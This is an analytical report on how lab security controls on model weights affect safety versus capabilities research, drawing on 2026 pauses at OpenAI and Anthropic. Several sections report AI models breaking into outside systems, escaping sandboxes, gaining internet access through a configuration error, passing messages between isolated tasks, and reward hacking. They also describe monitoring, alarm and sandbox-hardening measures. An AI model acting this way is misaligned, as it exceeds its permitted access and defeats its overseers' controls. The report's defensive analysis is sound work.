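The SL5 Task Force plans for companies to be able to switch to SL5 security within three to six months of deciding to. Waiting to switch makes sense only if running that security permanently would be very burdensome. The group has brought in researchers as well as security engineers. Its working groups cover machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel, but none is responsible for finding out which experiments would still be possible.

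Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI rather than security, wrote soon after the company released GPT-4.5 that a security measure that slowed research or products by half would be untenable, because competitors were only months behind. So would one that irritated researchers enough to make them leave for a rival. Companies therefore tighten security a little at a time, and only as far as they think competition allows. He thought that limiting the number of people with access to weights would make it harder for some employees to contribute, but that almost all uses of AI, even by the companies' own researchers, do not require such access.

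Like Thiergart, Brundage would protect weights strictly and much of the companies' know-how less strictly, because he expected that guarding most algorithmic secrets would cost too much. He also proposed that governments and philanthropists fund public software showing companies how to let employees sample from and fine-tune models without being able to take the weights. This software would serve much the same researchers as Tinker does. He did not propose adding a way to read activations.

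Brundage did not say how he arrived at his estimate that almost all uses need no direct access. Like RAND's similar premise, the estimate also has the weakness of counting every use equally.

Security staff inside the companies have written more about reviewing code than about guarding weights. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief of information security, gives one reason security causes delays. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and Claude writes about 80% of the code they merge. Reviews would have become a bottleneck if they had not kept pace, an effect known as Amdahl's law. For example, if a change takes eight hours to write and one hour to review, writing it eight times faster cuts the total from nine hours to two. The whole process is then only 4.5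 times as fast, and review takes up half of the total time.

Anthropic dealt with this by having Claude review work as well as write it. Approvals for access to weights are harder to automate, because a second person has to agree so that an attacker who takes over one account cannot reach the weights. AI agents speed up both safety and capabilities experiments, so the people who request weights most often will increasingly be the ones waiting for approvals.

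A list of exceptions to security controls would show where the controls interfere most, because teams usually request an exception when a rule blocks their work. When Anthropic described its ASL-3 protections in 2025, it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, but it did not say how many exceptions there were or which teams held them. If interpretability researchers held many, they would have noticed little effect from the controls in 2025 and would notice more as Anthropic withdrew the exceptions.

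Security staff also have reasons to limit access to model weights. In the podcast interview *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (AXRP, 2024), Ladish, who once worked on security at Anthropic, discussed the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model. Meta had offered the weights to researchers, and he thought it predictable that someone among thousands would leak them. He saw the weights' open circulation as a security failure, but it also gave him the material for a safety experiment. He planned to use a version of the model to test whether someone with the weights could cheaply undo its safety training. Most people assumed this was possible, but as far as he knew nobody had tested it.

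### Safety researchers

No interpretability researcher is known to have given a first-hand account of losing time to weight controls, though one may exist, perhaps in a podcast or in a statement by someone leaving a company. In the best-known description of the problem, Braun at Apollo Research lists frictions he expected under strict security rather than ones he had experienced.

The lack of reported delays has several possible explanations. The controls may be too new. Most companies were only approaching SL3 in the middle of 2025, and Anthropic did not report its default block on outbound traffic until August 2026. Researchers may also have worked around the controls, for example by using open models, and so not think of themselves as delayed. Or the controls may not slow them much.

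Staff have been willing to criticise their employers about other things. In November 2026, Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They worried that companies could not control their newest models and that executives would put profits first, but the article reports no complaints about access to weights. It was about whether companies should release the models, so sources had little reason to bring up approval queues. But if weight controls had been stopping important safety work, some of them might have mentioned it.

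Employees may also keep quiet because they fear for their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety staff, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). One of the three, Tomek Korbak, said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three denied leaking information and wrote that the dismissals had left colleagues "afraid to speak".

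The dispute was about information and contact with an outsider, and neither side mentioned access to weights. But it suggests that most of the public evidence will come from people who have left a company or who speak anonymously. Former employees can describe only the controls in place when they left, so if a company tightened its rules in 2026, few people may be able to describe the current ones freely.

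The existing accounts therefore cannot show whether restrictions slow safety or capabilities research more, because none describes how the same control affected both. Product and capabilities staff have described secrecy, security staff have described burdens on the whole company, and the safety researchers who have spoken publicly have mostly raised other concerns.

### A survey that would fill the gap

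An outside organisation could collect the missing accounts by anonymously surveying staff at several companies. It would need the companies' permission, because answering could otherwise breach employees' confidentiality agreements.

The survey should sort people by what they do with a model as well as by department. It could use Bucknall and Trager's categories of access, which are sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting a model's internals, modifying them, and having information about how the company made the model. A quantization engineer and an interpretability researcher could then both report inspecting weights, and the survey could compare their delays directly.

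| Whom to ask | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Safety and capabilities researchers | Which tasks last week required the weights or activations? How long did each take, and how much of that time went on approvals, blocked tools or moving data? Did you drop or change an experiment? |
| Security staff | How many requests for weights did each department make? How long did approvals take, how many did you refuse, and which teams hold exceptions? |
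| Engineers who maintain research interfaces | Which operations have researchers asked for, and how long did each take to add? |
| People who left or changed projects in the past two years | Did access affect the decision? What work did you give up? |
| Outside evaluators | What access did the company offer, and what could you not test with it? |

Asking people how many hours they lost to security in the previous week would work better than asking whether security slows them down, because a single infuriating delay can dominate someone's general impression. The surveyors could then calculate a slowdown factor for each person. Someone who lost six hours of a 40-hour week would have a factor of 40/34, or about 1.18.

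The survey should count time spent waiting for an approval as lost only if the researcher had nothing else useful to do. It should record the total wait separately, since the wait delays the result either way. It would also have to separate delays caused by security from other delays. A researcher who waits three days for activations may be waiting for free GPUs or for a colleague to repair the software, and removing the security controls would not shorten either wait.

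The calculation leaves out experiments that nobody attempted, so the question about dropped work matters as much as the one about hours. Respondents should say whether they used an open model instead of the restricted one, and whether that answered their original question.

A survey could settle some comparisons much more easily than others. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups' average slowdown factors, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the surveyors need about

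*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *d*²

people in each group, where *σ* measures how much individuals vary within a group. Suppose *σ* is 0.3. The illustrative calculation for whole departments gave slowdowns of 1.26 for safety and 1.13 for capabilities, and detecting that difference of 0.13 would take about 84 people from each department. If only half of those invited replied, the surveyors would have to invite 168 from each, more than some companies' entire safety staff. They would need several companies to take part.

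Comparing an interpretability team with a team developing reinforcement learning algorithms would be far easier. With their illustrative slowdowns of 1.6 and 1.1, the formula gives only six people per group. The formula is only approximate for groups that small, and one unusual person could distort the result, so 15 or 20 per group would be safer. The survey could therefore establish with few participants whether controls slow interpretability more than post-training research, even if the comparison between whole departments remained uncertain.

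Anonymity is hard to protect in small teams, because a company with eight interpretability researchers could guess who had complained. The surveyors could combine teams from different companies and publish only group averages, but they could not then compare one company's controls with another's.

Surveyors could run the survey before and after a company tightens its controls and compare each person's answers with their earlier ones. That would remove much of the variation between individuals, so a smaller sample would be enough. Anthropic's plan to move some systems into isolated environments would offer an opportunity, if the first round took place before the move.

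Survey respondents could still exaggerate. Safety researchers who hope for an exemption and capabilities researchers who want looser rules both have a reason to report long delays. Companies could check some of the answers against their own records. The logs of Anthropic's two-party control should show how long each person waited and roughly what for. Security staff could remove the names, sort the requests by type of research, and give the surveyors the median wait for each type. Those medians would also cover people who ignored the questionnaire.

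## The research pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI on 18 August 2026 and Anthropic on 31 August each published an account of the research it had stopped while tightening the systems around its models. Both companies delayed more work in the autumn. The accounts give outsiders some idea of which teams stop first and which resume first. They are only loosely comparable to weight controls, though, because both companies were mainly restricting what their models could access, rather than which employees could access the weights.

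### What OpenAI stopped in August

OpenAI acted after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July and early evidence suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, might have a dangerous level of hacking ability. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, calls that level "Critical". Forlini reports that the policy committed the company to pausing development once a model reached that level.

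*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is OpenAI's own account of its pause. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited form of code execution, then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and used the time to look for weaknesses in its research environments. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while staff ran smaller training runs and evaluations to check how the model behaved.

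Other research and customer products continued during the pause, according to Forlini. 刘 (2026) reported in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to launch a new model soon and thought the pause would affect later releases. The pause therefore stopped the capabilities work closest to the company's strongest future models.

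OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figures, and "frontier research" covers both safety and capabilities research.

### Restrictions on models rather than on staff

OpenAI's August controls depended on what a model could do during an experiment, so they affected different researchers than controls on weights do. For example, two-party control would hardly affect an evaluator who gives a model tools and watches whether it misuses them, but OpenAI's ban on running code would have stopped that evaluation on the first day.

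The August ban probably left much interpretability research unaffected, because reading a model's activations while it processes plain text doesn't require tool calls or running code the model has written.

The pauses disrupted reinforcement learning because models now train by writing and running code, often with tools. They would have had little effect on someone comparing optimizers on a small model.

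One item on OpenAI's list resembles a weight control. The company said it had reduced standing privileges in its research environment, meaning permissions that people or programs hold all the time rather than request when needed. It did not say whose privileges it had reduced. The rest of the August evidence concerns safety research that lets models act, and has almost no bearing on the claim that weight controls slow interpretability research most.

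### Safety workloads first in the queue

OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra and to any other work related to hacking. On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads did not yet meet the new standard and stayed paused until engineers could move them to hardened environments. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment workloads first.

Moving a small group to the front of a queue like this can save it a lot of time while delaying everyone else only a little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has paused 100 workloads, 20 of them from safety teams, and that its engineers can move five a week. If they choose at random, the average workload returns after 10.5 weeks, whichever team owns it. If they take the safety workloads first, those return after 2.5 weeks on average, eight weeks sooner, and the rest return after 12.5 weeks, two weeks later.

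The result depends on how hard each workload is to move. Safety experiments are often one-off projects with unusual code, while a large training run has a whole team to adapt it. If every safety workload took twice the effort of an ordinary one and safety teams went first, they would wait 4.5 weeks on average and other teams 16.5, compared with about 12.5 weeks for everyone in a random order. Priority would still help safety teams a lot, but it would delay other teams more than if all workloads took equal effort.

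OpenAI did not say how it decided which workloads counted as safety and alignment, and the line is not always obvious. For example, the company listed better reward models, the programs that score a model's behaviour during training, as an alignment technique. Better reward models would discourage cheating, but they would probably also make the product more useful. A broad definition would give priority to some capabilities work as well, so the other priority work would wait longer.

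### What monitoring costs

OpenAI's new monitoring works in stages. Activation classifiers, which resemble the probes that interpretability researchers train, inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use much more compute and look for data theft, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as running the model being monitored, although the figure varies considerably between workloads.

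If a team has a fixed amount of computing power and spends a share *m* of it on monitored inference, then

slowdown = 1 + 0.2 × *m*.

An evaluation in which a model works through tasks with tools is almost all inference, so it slows by a factor of about 1.2. A reinforcement learning run also uses computing power to adjust the weights, so if inference took 70% of the total, the run would slow by a factor of 1.14. Evaluators would therefore lose a slightly larger share of their computing power than a training team, although the training team would lose far more in total.

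Losing computing power may not slow evaluators much. Someone who spends a week reading transcripts will hardly notice if the transcripts took six hours to produce instead of five. The loss delays a reinforcement learning team more, because the team has to wait for long runs that may take days longer to finish.

In August the requirement covered all use of Astra with tools, as well as reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, another OpenAI model. It did not cover interpretability experiments on plain text. By November the monitors were tracking all activity by the company's most capable research models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). That would include interpretability experiments on those models.

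Alarms could hinder safety research more than the computing costs do. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Researchers who study deception or attempts to escape a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) deliberately provoke the behaviour that monitors are meant to detect, so they would probably set off more alarms than someone testing an optimizer. Braun had expected lockouts after false alarms, among other frictions. Safety staff who answer the pages also lose time for their own research. OpenAI did not publish the number of alarms, so the size of both effects is unknown.

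### OpenAI's second pause and what has resumed

On 20 September OpenAI paused again, after its monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. EconoTimes reports that this pause lasted until 1 October and covered both training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. The eleven-day halt to evaluations also stopped safety research, and EconoTimes mentions no exception for safety work.

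On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The company later said the pause had ended three weeks before this announcement. Either some of the work resumed later than the rest, or OpenAI waited to announce it.

Training resumed in a different form. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and testing frontier models. OpenAI had its strongest models attack these environments, and the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and pass messages between tasks that should have been isolated. Offline training presumably burdens capabilities teams more than safety teams, because capabilities teams need enormous numbers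 of practice tasks and must now provide offline copies or substitutes for anything those tasks would have used from the web. But working offline also limits evaluators who want to know how a model behaves on the real internet.

On 18 November OpenAI described its current rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes's summary, a model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. Output from frontier research models also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable, so an outage would halt every experiment that runs those models, including the safety team's. EconoTimes does not give the order in which the Astra workloads paused in August resumed, so it is not clear how long the safety workloads at the front of that queue waited.

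OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, during the second pause, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under that rule, if security controls stretched the assessment for one run from four weeks to six, the run would continue two weeks later, so the delay to safety research would also delay capabilities research.

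As long as the company keeps to that rule, its training cannot get ahead of the required assessment, even if safety work is slow. But the rule would protect only the safety work that the documentation requires, so a long-term interpretability project could fall years behind without delaying any training run. A rival with no such rule could also continue as before.

### Anthropic's pauses after July

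Anthropic paused outside organisations' cybersecurity evaluations of pre-release models, and briefly paused its own evaluations, after several incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It did not say how long the outside evaluations stopped. It said it had made the changes over the past month, and the evaluations had resumed by 31 August, so the pause probably lasted about a month at most.

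These evaluations are safety research because they measure whether a model could carry out or assist an attack, but weight controls barely affect them. They stopped because the danger came from what the models did during testing.

For several weeks, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed human review, and others needed a better version of the classifier that detects escape attempts. The company said it wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

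The classifier Anthropic built for its evaluations blocks an action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. This is sensible for most tests, but it stops an experiment on how models escape at the first attempt, so researchers studying escape would need a safer place to let the model continue.

Outside evaluators also face a lasting burden. Anthropic has asked organisations that test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

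- By default, run cybersecurity evaluations in a hardened sandbox without internet access, and check the configuration before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for ways out of the sandbox first, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that each challenge has a solution, because an agent that cannot finish a task often looks for other routes.
- Run a monitor that alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model goes beyond its permitted scope.

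Hardening a sandbox is mostly one-time work, so it slows organisations that run few evaluations the most. If it takes 200 hours, an outside group that runs ten 40-hour evaluations a year needs 600 hours in the first year instead of 400, a slowdown factor of 1.5. For a company that runs 200 such evaluations, the factor is 1.025. Anthropic follows the same practices, but it can spread the hours over much more work.

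A pause can also permanently prevent outsiders from running some experiments. If an evaluator has three weeks with a model before its release and a pause takes up two of them, the evaluator can do only a third of the planned tests unless the company postpones the release.

Some safety research grew because of the incidents. Anthropic's staff used interpretability methods to check whether the models' internal states represented the systems they were attacking as real. The company also reported deliberately training a model on 80 reinforcement learning environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to get high scores. Anthropic's production models did not behave that badly in the same simulations. The safety team kept working on the company's models while parts of reinforcement learning were paused, although Anthropic did not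 say how many people took part.

Two of Anthropic's larger interruptions came before July. In April it froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for roughly a month, because it was creating them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% for problems such as rewards that a model could obtain by cheating, and reinstated those only after repairs. The transfer of about 150 product engineers also took place in the spring, and product teams stopped developing most new features during that time. Axios reported the transfer alongside the August pauses, but Anthropic wrote that most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work by early summer.

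### The delay to pre-training

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

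Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pre-training, although CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) called it a delay to a release. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that the rest of Anthropic's research and development was not affected. CyberScoop also quotes Amodei on a separate pause in the general release of new frontier models, to allow time for better misuse classifiers, and on a delay to the full internal use of one model.

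The pre-training delay is more relevant to the dispute about weights than anything the companies did in August. Weight security was one of its two main purposes, and the delay slowed capabilities research. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. The delay may set research back by less than six weeks, because pre-training researchers can continue with small models and the company can use the idle chips for other work.

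The delay happens once, while Anthropic installs security. Anthropic can most easily protect a model's weights before they exist, so the people who were about to train the model have to wait. Once training begins, the new protections will apply to everyone who works on the model. Evaluators and interpretability researchers need to work on the strongest model, so they may work under those protections for longer than the pre-training team waited.

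Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference to alignment and related safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). A transfer of that size can outweigh a substantial slowdown from security controls. If the invented company from earlier, with 500 capabilities researchers and 50 safety researchers, moved 100 people from capabilities to safety, and they were half as productive as the existing safety staff, the safety department would do the work of 100 people. Security controls with a slowdown factor of 1.33 would reduce that to about 75, still 50% more than before the move. Capabilities research would lose a fifth of its staff.

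*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, which CyberScoop describes as an experiment. Unlike most of the other measures, the wait depends on the purpose of the work. It directly delays capabilities research but, as both outlets describe it, would not prevent an evaluator from testing the new model during those two weeks. CyberScoop also reports that Anthropic has given METR and other outside evaluators "employee-like access" to its models. If they work in Anthropic's own environments, they will not each have to build a hardened sandbox.

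### Adding up the pauses

The table lists the main interruptions at both companies.

| Work | Paused? | For how long | Order of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| Running frontier models with code execution or internet-capable tools | Yes, from July | Varied by workload | A limited route for running code first, then one workload at a time |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Yes | Two weeks | Some work had resumed by 18 August |
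| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold on 18 August | No end date given then | After smaller runs and evaluations |
| Astra workloads below the new security standard | Yes | Many still paused on 18 August | Safety and alignment first |
| Smaller-scale training and evaluations | No | | |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Yes | 20 September to 1 October | No order given |
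| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Changes to production reinforcement learning environments | Yes, in April | About a month | Each environment after re-certification |
| Most new product features | Yes, in spring | Until early summer for most teams | Each team after meeting its exit criteria |
| In-house cybersecurity evaluations | Yes | Briefly | After new safeguards |
| Outside cybersecurity evaluations of pre-release models | Yes | No length given; resumed by 31 August | Under the new practices |
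| Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Yes | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | The rest after manual review or a better classifier |
| Pre-training of the next model | Delayed from November | At least six weeks | January, or later if safeguards fall short |

The pauses stopped more capabilities projects than safety projects, and for longer. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models closest to release for two weeks in the summer and 11 days in September, 25 days in total. Over the 140 days from 1 July to 18 November, that gives a slowdown factor of 140/115, or about 1.22. Over a full year with no other pauses, the factor falls to 1.07. These estimates assume that the researchers achieved nothing useful while their runs were paused, which is unlikely.

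No similar estimate is possible for safety research, because neither company published how long its safety workloads waited. A short pause could have made an evaluator miss the only chance to test a model before release, while a two-week pause might have done little harm to an alignment researcher's work. Neither company measured its researchers' output during the pauses, and the staff transfers would complicate the comparison even if they had.

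The companies also chose what to disclose. Both were under public pressure to show that they took safety seriously, so they had more reason to announce a halt to a large training run than a stalled interpretability project. 刘 describes online sceptics who asked what evidence outsiders could check, others who suspected marketing, and some who wondered whether "safety" might become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly.

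Readers of a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, raised a similar doubt about Anthropic's delay. One suggested that the company might have just finished pre-training other models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that employees would expose a fake pause. That is a reasonable expectation for a claim as specific and public as Amodei's, but employees are less likely to correct details such as who waited longest for a hardened environment, because few would know them and fewer would risk their jobs over them.

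## Exemptions for safety teams and their security cost

To avoid slowing its safety research, a company can loosen controls for safety staff only. OpenAI took a mild version of this approach in August 2026, when it moved safety and alignment workloads into its hardened environments first. Stronger versions would let safety researchers access the weights in ways their colleagues cannot. Any exemption reduces delays for researchers but also gives attackers some opening, and the size of both effects varies a great deal.

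### The range of exemptions

The loosest exemption is standing access. The company lets named safety researchers run their own code on machines that hold the weights at any time, without waiting for approval or using an interface that limits what they can try. An interpretability team that took 1.6 times as long under the controls in the earlier example would return to its normal speed. But anyone who takes over one of those researchers' accounts can also reach the weights at any time, and the newly published software that researchers like to import gives attackers another way in. Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access in 2026.

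Time-limited grants are more restrictive than standing access. Anthropic's two-party control already uses them for all staff, so an exemption would consist of longer grants for safety researchers. If a researcher runs 20 one-hour experiments a week and each approval takes half an hour, approving every experiment separately adds ten hours, making the work take 1.5 times as long. A single approval for the whole week adds half an hour, making it take 1.025 times as long. An attacker who steals a researcher's password and must use it that day will usually find no grant open, but one who can stay hidden in the account for a month only has to wait for the next grant.

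A company can also put a copy of the weights in a separate room or computing cluster for safety research. Researchers inside write code interactively and store terabytes of activations beside the model, and only small results leave. The egress cap then no longer hinders interpretability research, and researchers no longer have to wait before each short experiment. They may still have to travel to the room, screen any software they bring in, and do without outside AI assistants.

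If a safety team gets its own copy of the weights, the company has one more to guard. The team also runs unreviewed code next to that copy, which the draft SL5 standard would forbid. A strict limit on how much data can leave removes much of that risk. If four gigabytes could leave each week, enough for one finished sparse autoencoder, a thief would need 500 weeks to smuggle out a two-terabyte model. The limit would not stop someone from carrying out a disk, so the room also needs guards.

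Moving safety teams to the front of the queue for secure environments shortens their wait before they can start work. It adds almost no security risk, because they work under the same rules as everyone else once inside. But it doesn't reduce the delay the environment adds to each experiment, so it does little for a team that runs hundreds of short analyses.

The most restrictive exemption lets safety researchers develop methods on smaller models or early checkpoints without asking permission. It gives them no special access to the finished version of the strongest model, even when they need to test it. A thief who stole a checkpoint saved a tenth of the way through a $200 million training run would still have to pay for about $180 million of training. Stealing a late checkpoint would avoid most of that cost, and even a small model may reveal the company's newest techniques.

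| Exemption | Delay it removes | Delay that remains | Exposure it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing weight access | Approvals and interface limits | Almost none | One more permanent route to the weights per person |
| Longer time-limited grants | Most approvals | One approval per grant | A route that is open during each grant |
| Dedicated secure room or cluster | Approvals inside; moving large files | Travel, software screening, checks on results | Another copy of the weights, beside unreviewed code |
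| First place in the queue | The wait for a secure environment | The environment's own rules | Almost none |
| Small models or early checkpoints | Approvals while developing methods | Full controls on the finished model | Theft of a weaker model and perhaps of techniques |

### METR's access to Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from the non-profit evaluator METR "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), which sounds like the loosest of these exemptions. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it lets evaluators see the information and publish their own conclusions.

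The fullest press account of the terms is 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, published on a Japanese news site. Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space, and access to internal tools and systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. It encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risk. The six work under enforceable contracts, and METR excludes its other employees from the work, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

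Anthropic withholds a few categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. Its reasons for withholding the architectural details are that evaluators also work with rival companies, and that a leak would be risky but the details seldom matter for judging risk. When they do matter, the team can get them with explicit internal approval.

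Neither 春夏冬 nor EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) mentions weights, so it is unclear whether the six can access them. The phrase "employee-like" does not imply that they can, since most employees have no direct access to weights either. The rule on architecture suggests that METR does not receive the weight files by default, because the size and shape of each matrix would reveal much of what Anthropic is withholding. METR could still prompt unreleased models, and perhaps read activations through an internal tool, without seeing the architecture.

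METR's arrangement is clearly an exemption from secrecy, but only possibly one from weight controls. It eases the problem Bucknall and Trager's interviewees described, of studying a model without knowing how the company trained it. An interpretability team at Anthropic that already knows how the company trained its models would gain nothing from the same terms.

Anthropic also limits what the evaluators may publish. METR can publish without the company's consent, but Anthropic can demand redactions in categories fixed beforehand and decides what falls into them. METR may disclose what access it had. Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, and only METR is in the top one. In the lowest tier, Anthropic chooses what to provide for a narrow question, and evaluators need its approval to publish. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, worked under similar terms when it reviewed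 an Anthropic risk report earlier in 2026. It received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had a broader right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose this removal and state whether its findings depended on the missing material. A company can therefore give a few evaluators deep access and still redact confidential information from what they publish, but redaction does not stop an attacker who breaks into the evaluators' accounts.

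Attackers target evaluators. METR reported two notable security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly reachable systems. METR believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information in either incident. Company hardware and office space reduce this exposure because the six can work on Anthropic's material without moving it onto METR's own systems.

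OpenAI chose narrower terms in November. Its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), give each group the access its evaluation needs, which can include checkpoints, source code and training data. Mowshowitz objects that this falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

The narrower terms may still give interpretability researchers deeper access. Goodfire's researchers will use the company's own platform to analyse model internals, which requires at least the activations. Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI with selected models and training checkpoints. Access to checkpoints does not necessarily mean holding the files, though. METR's terms for OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run specify sampling from checkpoints, which needs only an interface.

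Some outsiders may eventually need more access. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that reproducing a test may require a model's weights. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their access.

### RUSI's framework for outside evaluators

METR's terms came from one negotiation. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, has tried to write general rules for such arrangements. Google supported the project, whose taskforce held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts, some from AI companies. The resulting paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), adopts the three levels of access from *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* and places fine-tuning, token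 probabilities and selected activations in the middle level.

They then rate how much each type of access contributes to each kind of security risk. High means the access is a main mechanism of the attack, medium means it helps noticeably, and low means it contributes little or indirectly. The table gives their ratings for three types of access and five of the risks.

| Type of access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts its purpose |
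|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that the riskiest kind of access is the ability to change a model's internals, because an evaluator, or someone using the evaluator's account, could remove safety controls or plant a backdoor that affects every later user. Prompting is among the least risky, but an attacker can still train an imitation of a model on its answers, a technique called distillation.

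The ratings are too coarse for exempting interpretability research. Hurel and colleagues put activations and weights in the same row, so a researcher who reads one layer's activations through an interface gets the same high rating for theft risk as one who can copy the whole model. Fine-tuning falls under changing internals, the riskiest row, although a service like Tinker keeps the original weights fixed and out of the customer's hands. A company that applied the ratings literally would refuse both kinds of access, which are among the ways to exempt safety work that add the least security risk. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, expect to revise them, and intended the framework as a tool for discussing requests rather than a rule for deciding them.

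Their list of controls is more useful for designing exemptions. They recommend secure enclaves for weight access, environments that do not allow exports, and reviewed logs to guard against theft. They also want credentials that expire automatically and searches for dormant accounts, so that access does not outlast its purpose. They would check an evaluator's security before granting any access and require the evaluator by contract to destroy data afterwards. They assign most technical controls to the developer and nearly all the others to the developer and evaluator jointly.

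The framework covers outside evaluators of closed models, not a company's own staff, but most of these controls would also work for employees. Expiring credentials matter most for standing exemptions, since researchers change projects and few remember to give up permissions they no longer use. Enclaves may take longer to put in place. Brundage, writing soon after GPT-4.5 came out, said that by all accounts the chip features that keep a model encrypted while it runs did not yet scale to the weights of production models.

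### How risk grows with the number of people

An attacker can reach the weights through anyone who has direct access, by bribing them, threatening them or taking over their account. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker compromises a given person within a year, and *n* the number of authorised people. If the compromises are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Nobody has published a measured value of *p*. With an assumed 0.5%, the chance is about 10% for 20 people and 63% for 200. Two-party control makes theft harder, because a thief may need to compromise both the person who asks for access and the person who approves it. The chance that an attacker compromises at least two people in a year is

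1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

| Authorised people | At least one compromised in a year | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| 55 | 24% | 3% |
| 200 | 63% | 26% |
| 550 | 94% | 76% |

The last column assumes that an honest approver always notices a bad request. In practice, a compromised researcher can give an ordinary reason and the approver will usually agree, so the true figure lies between the two columns.

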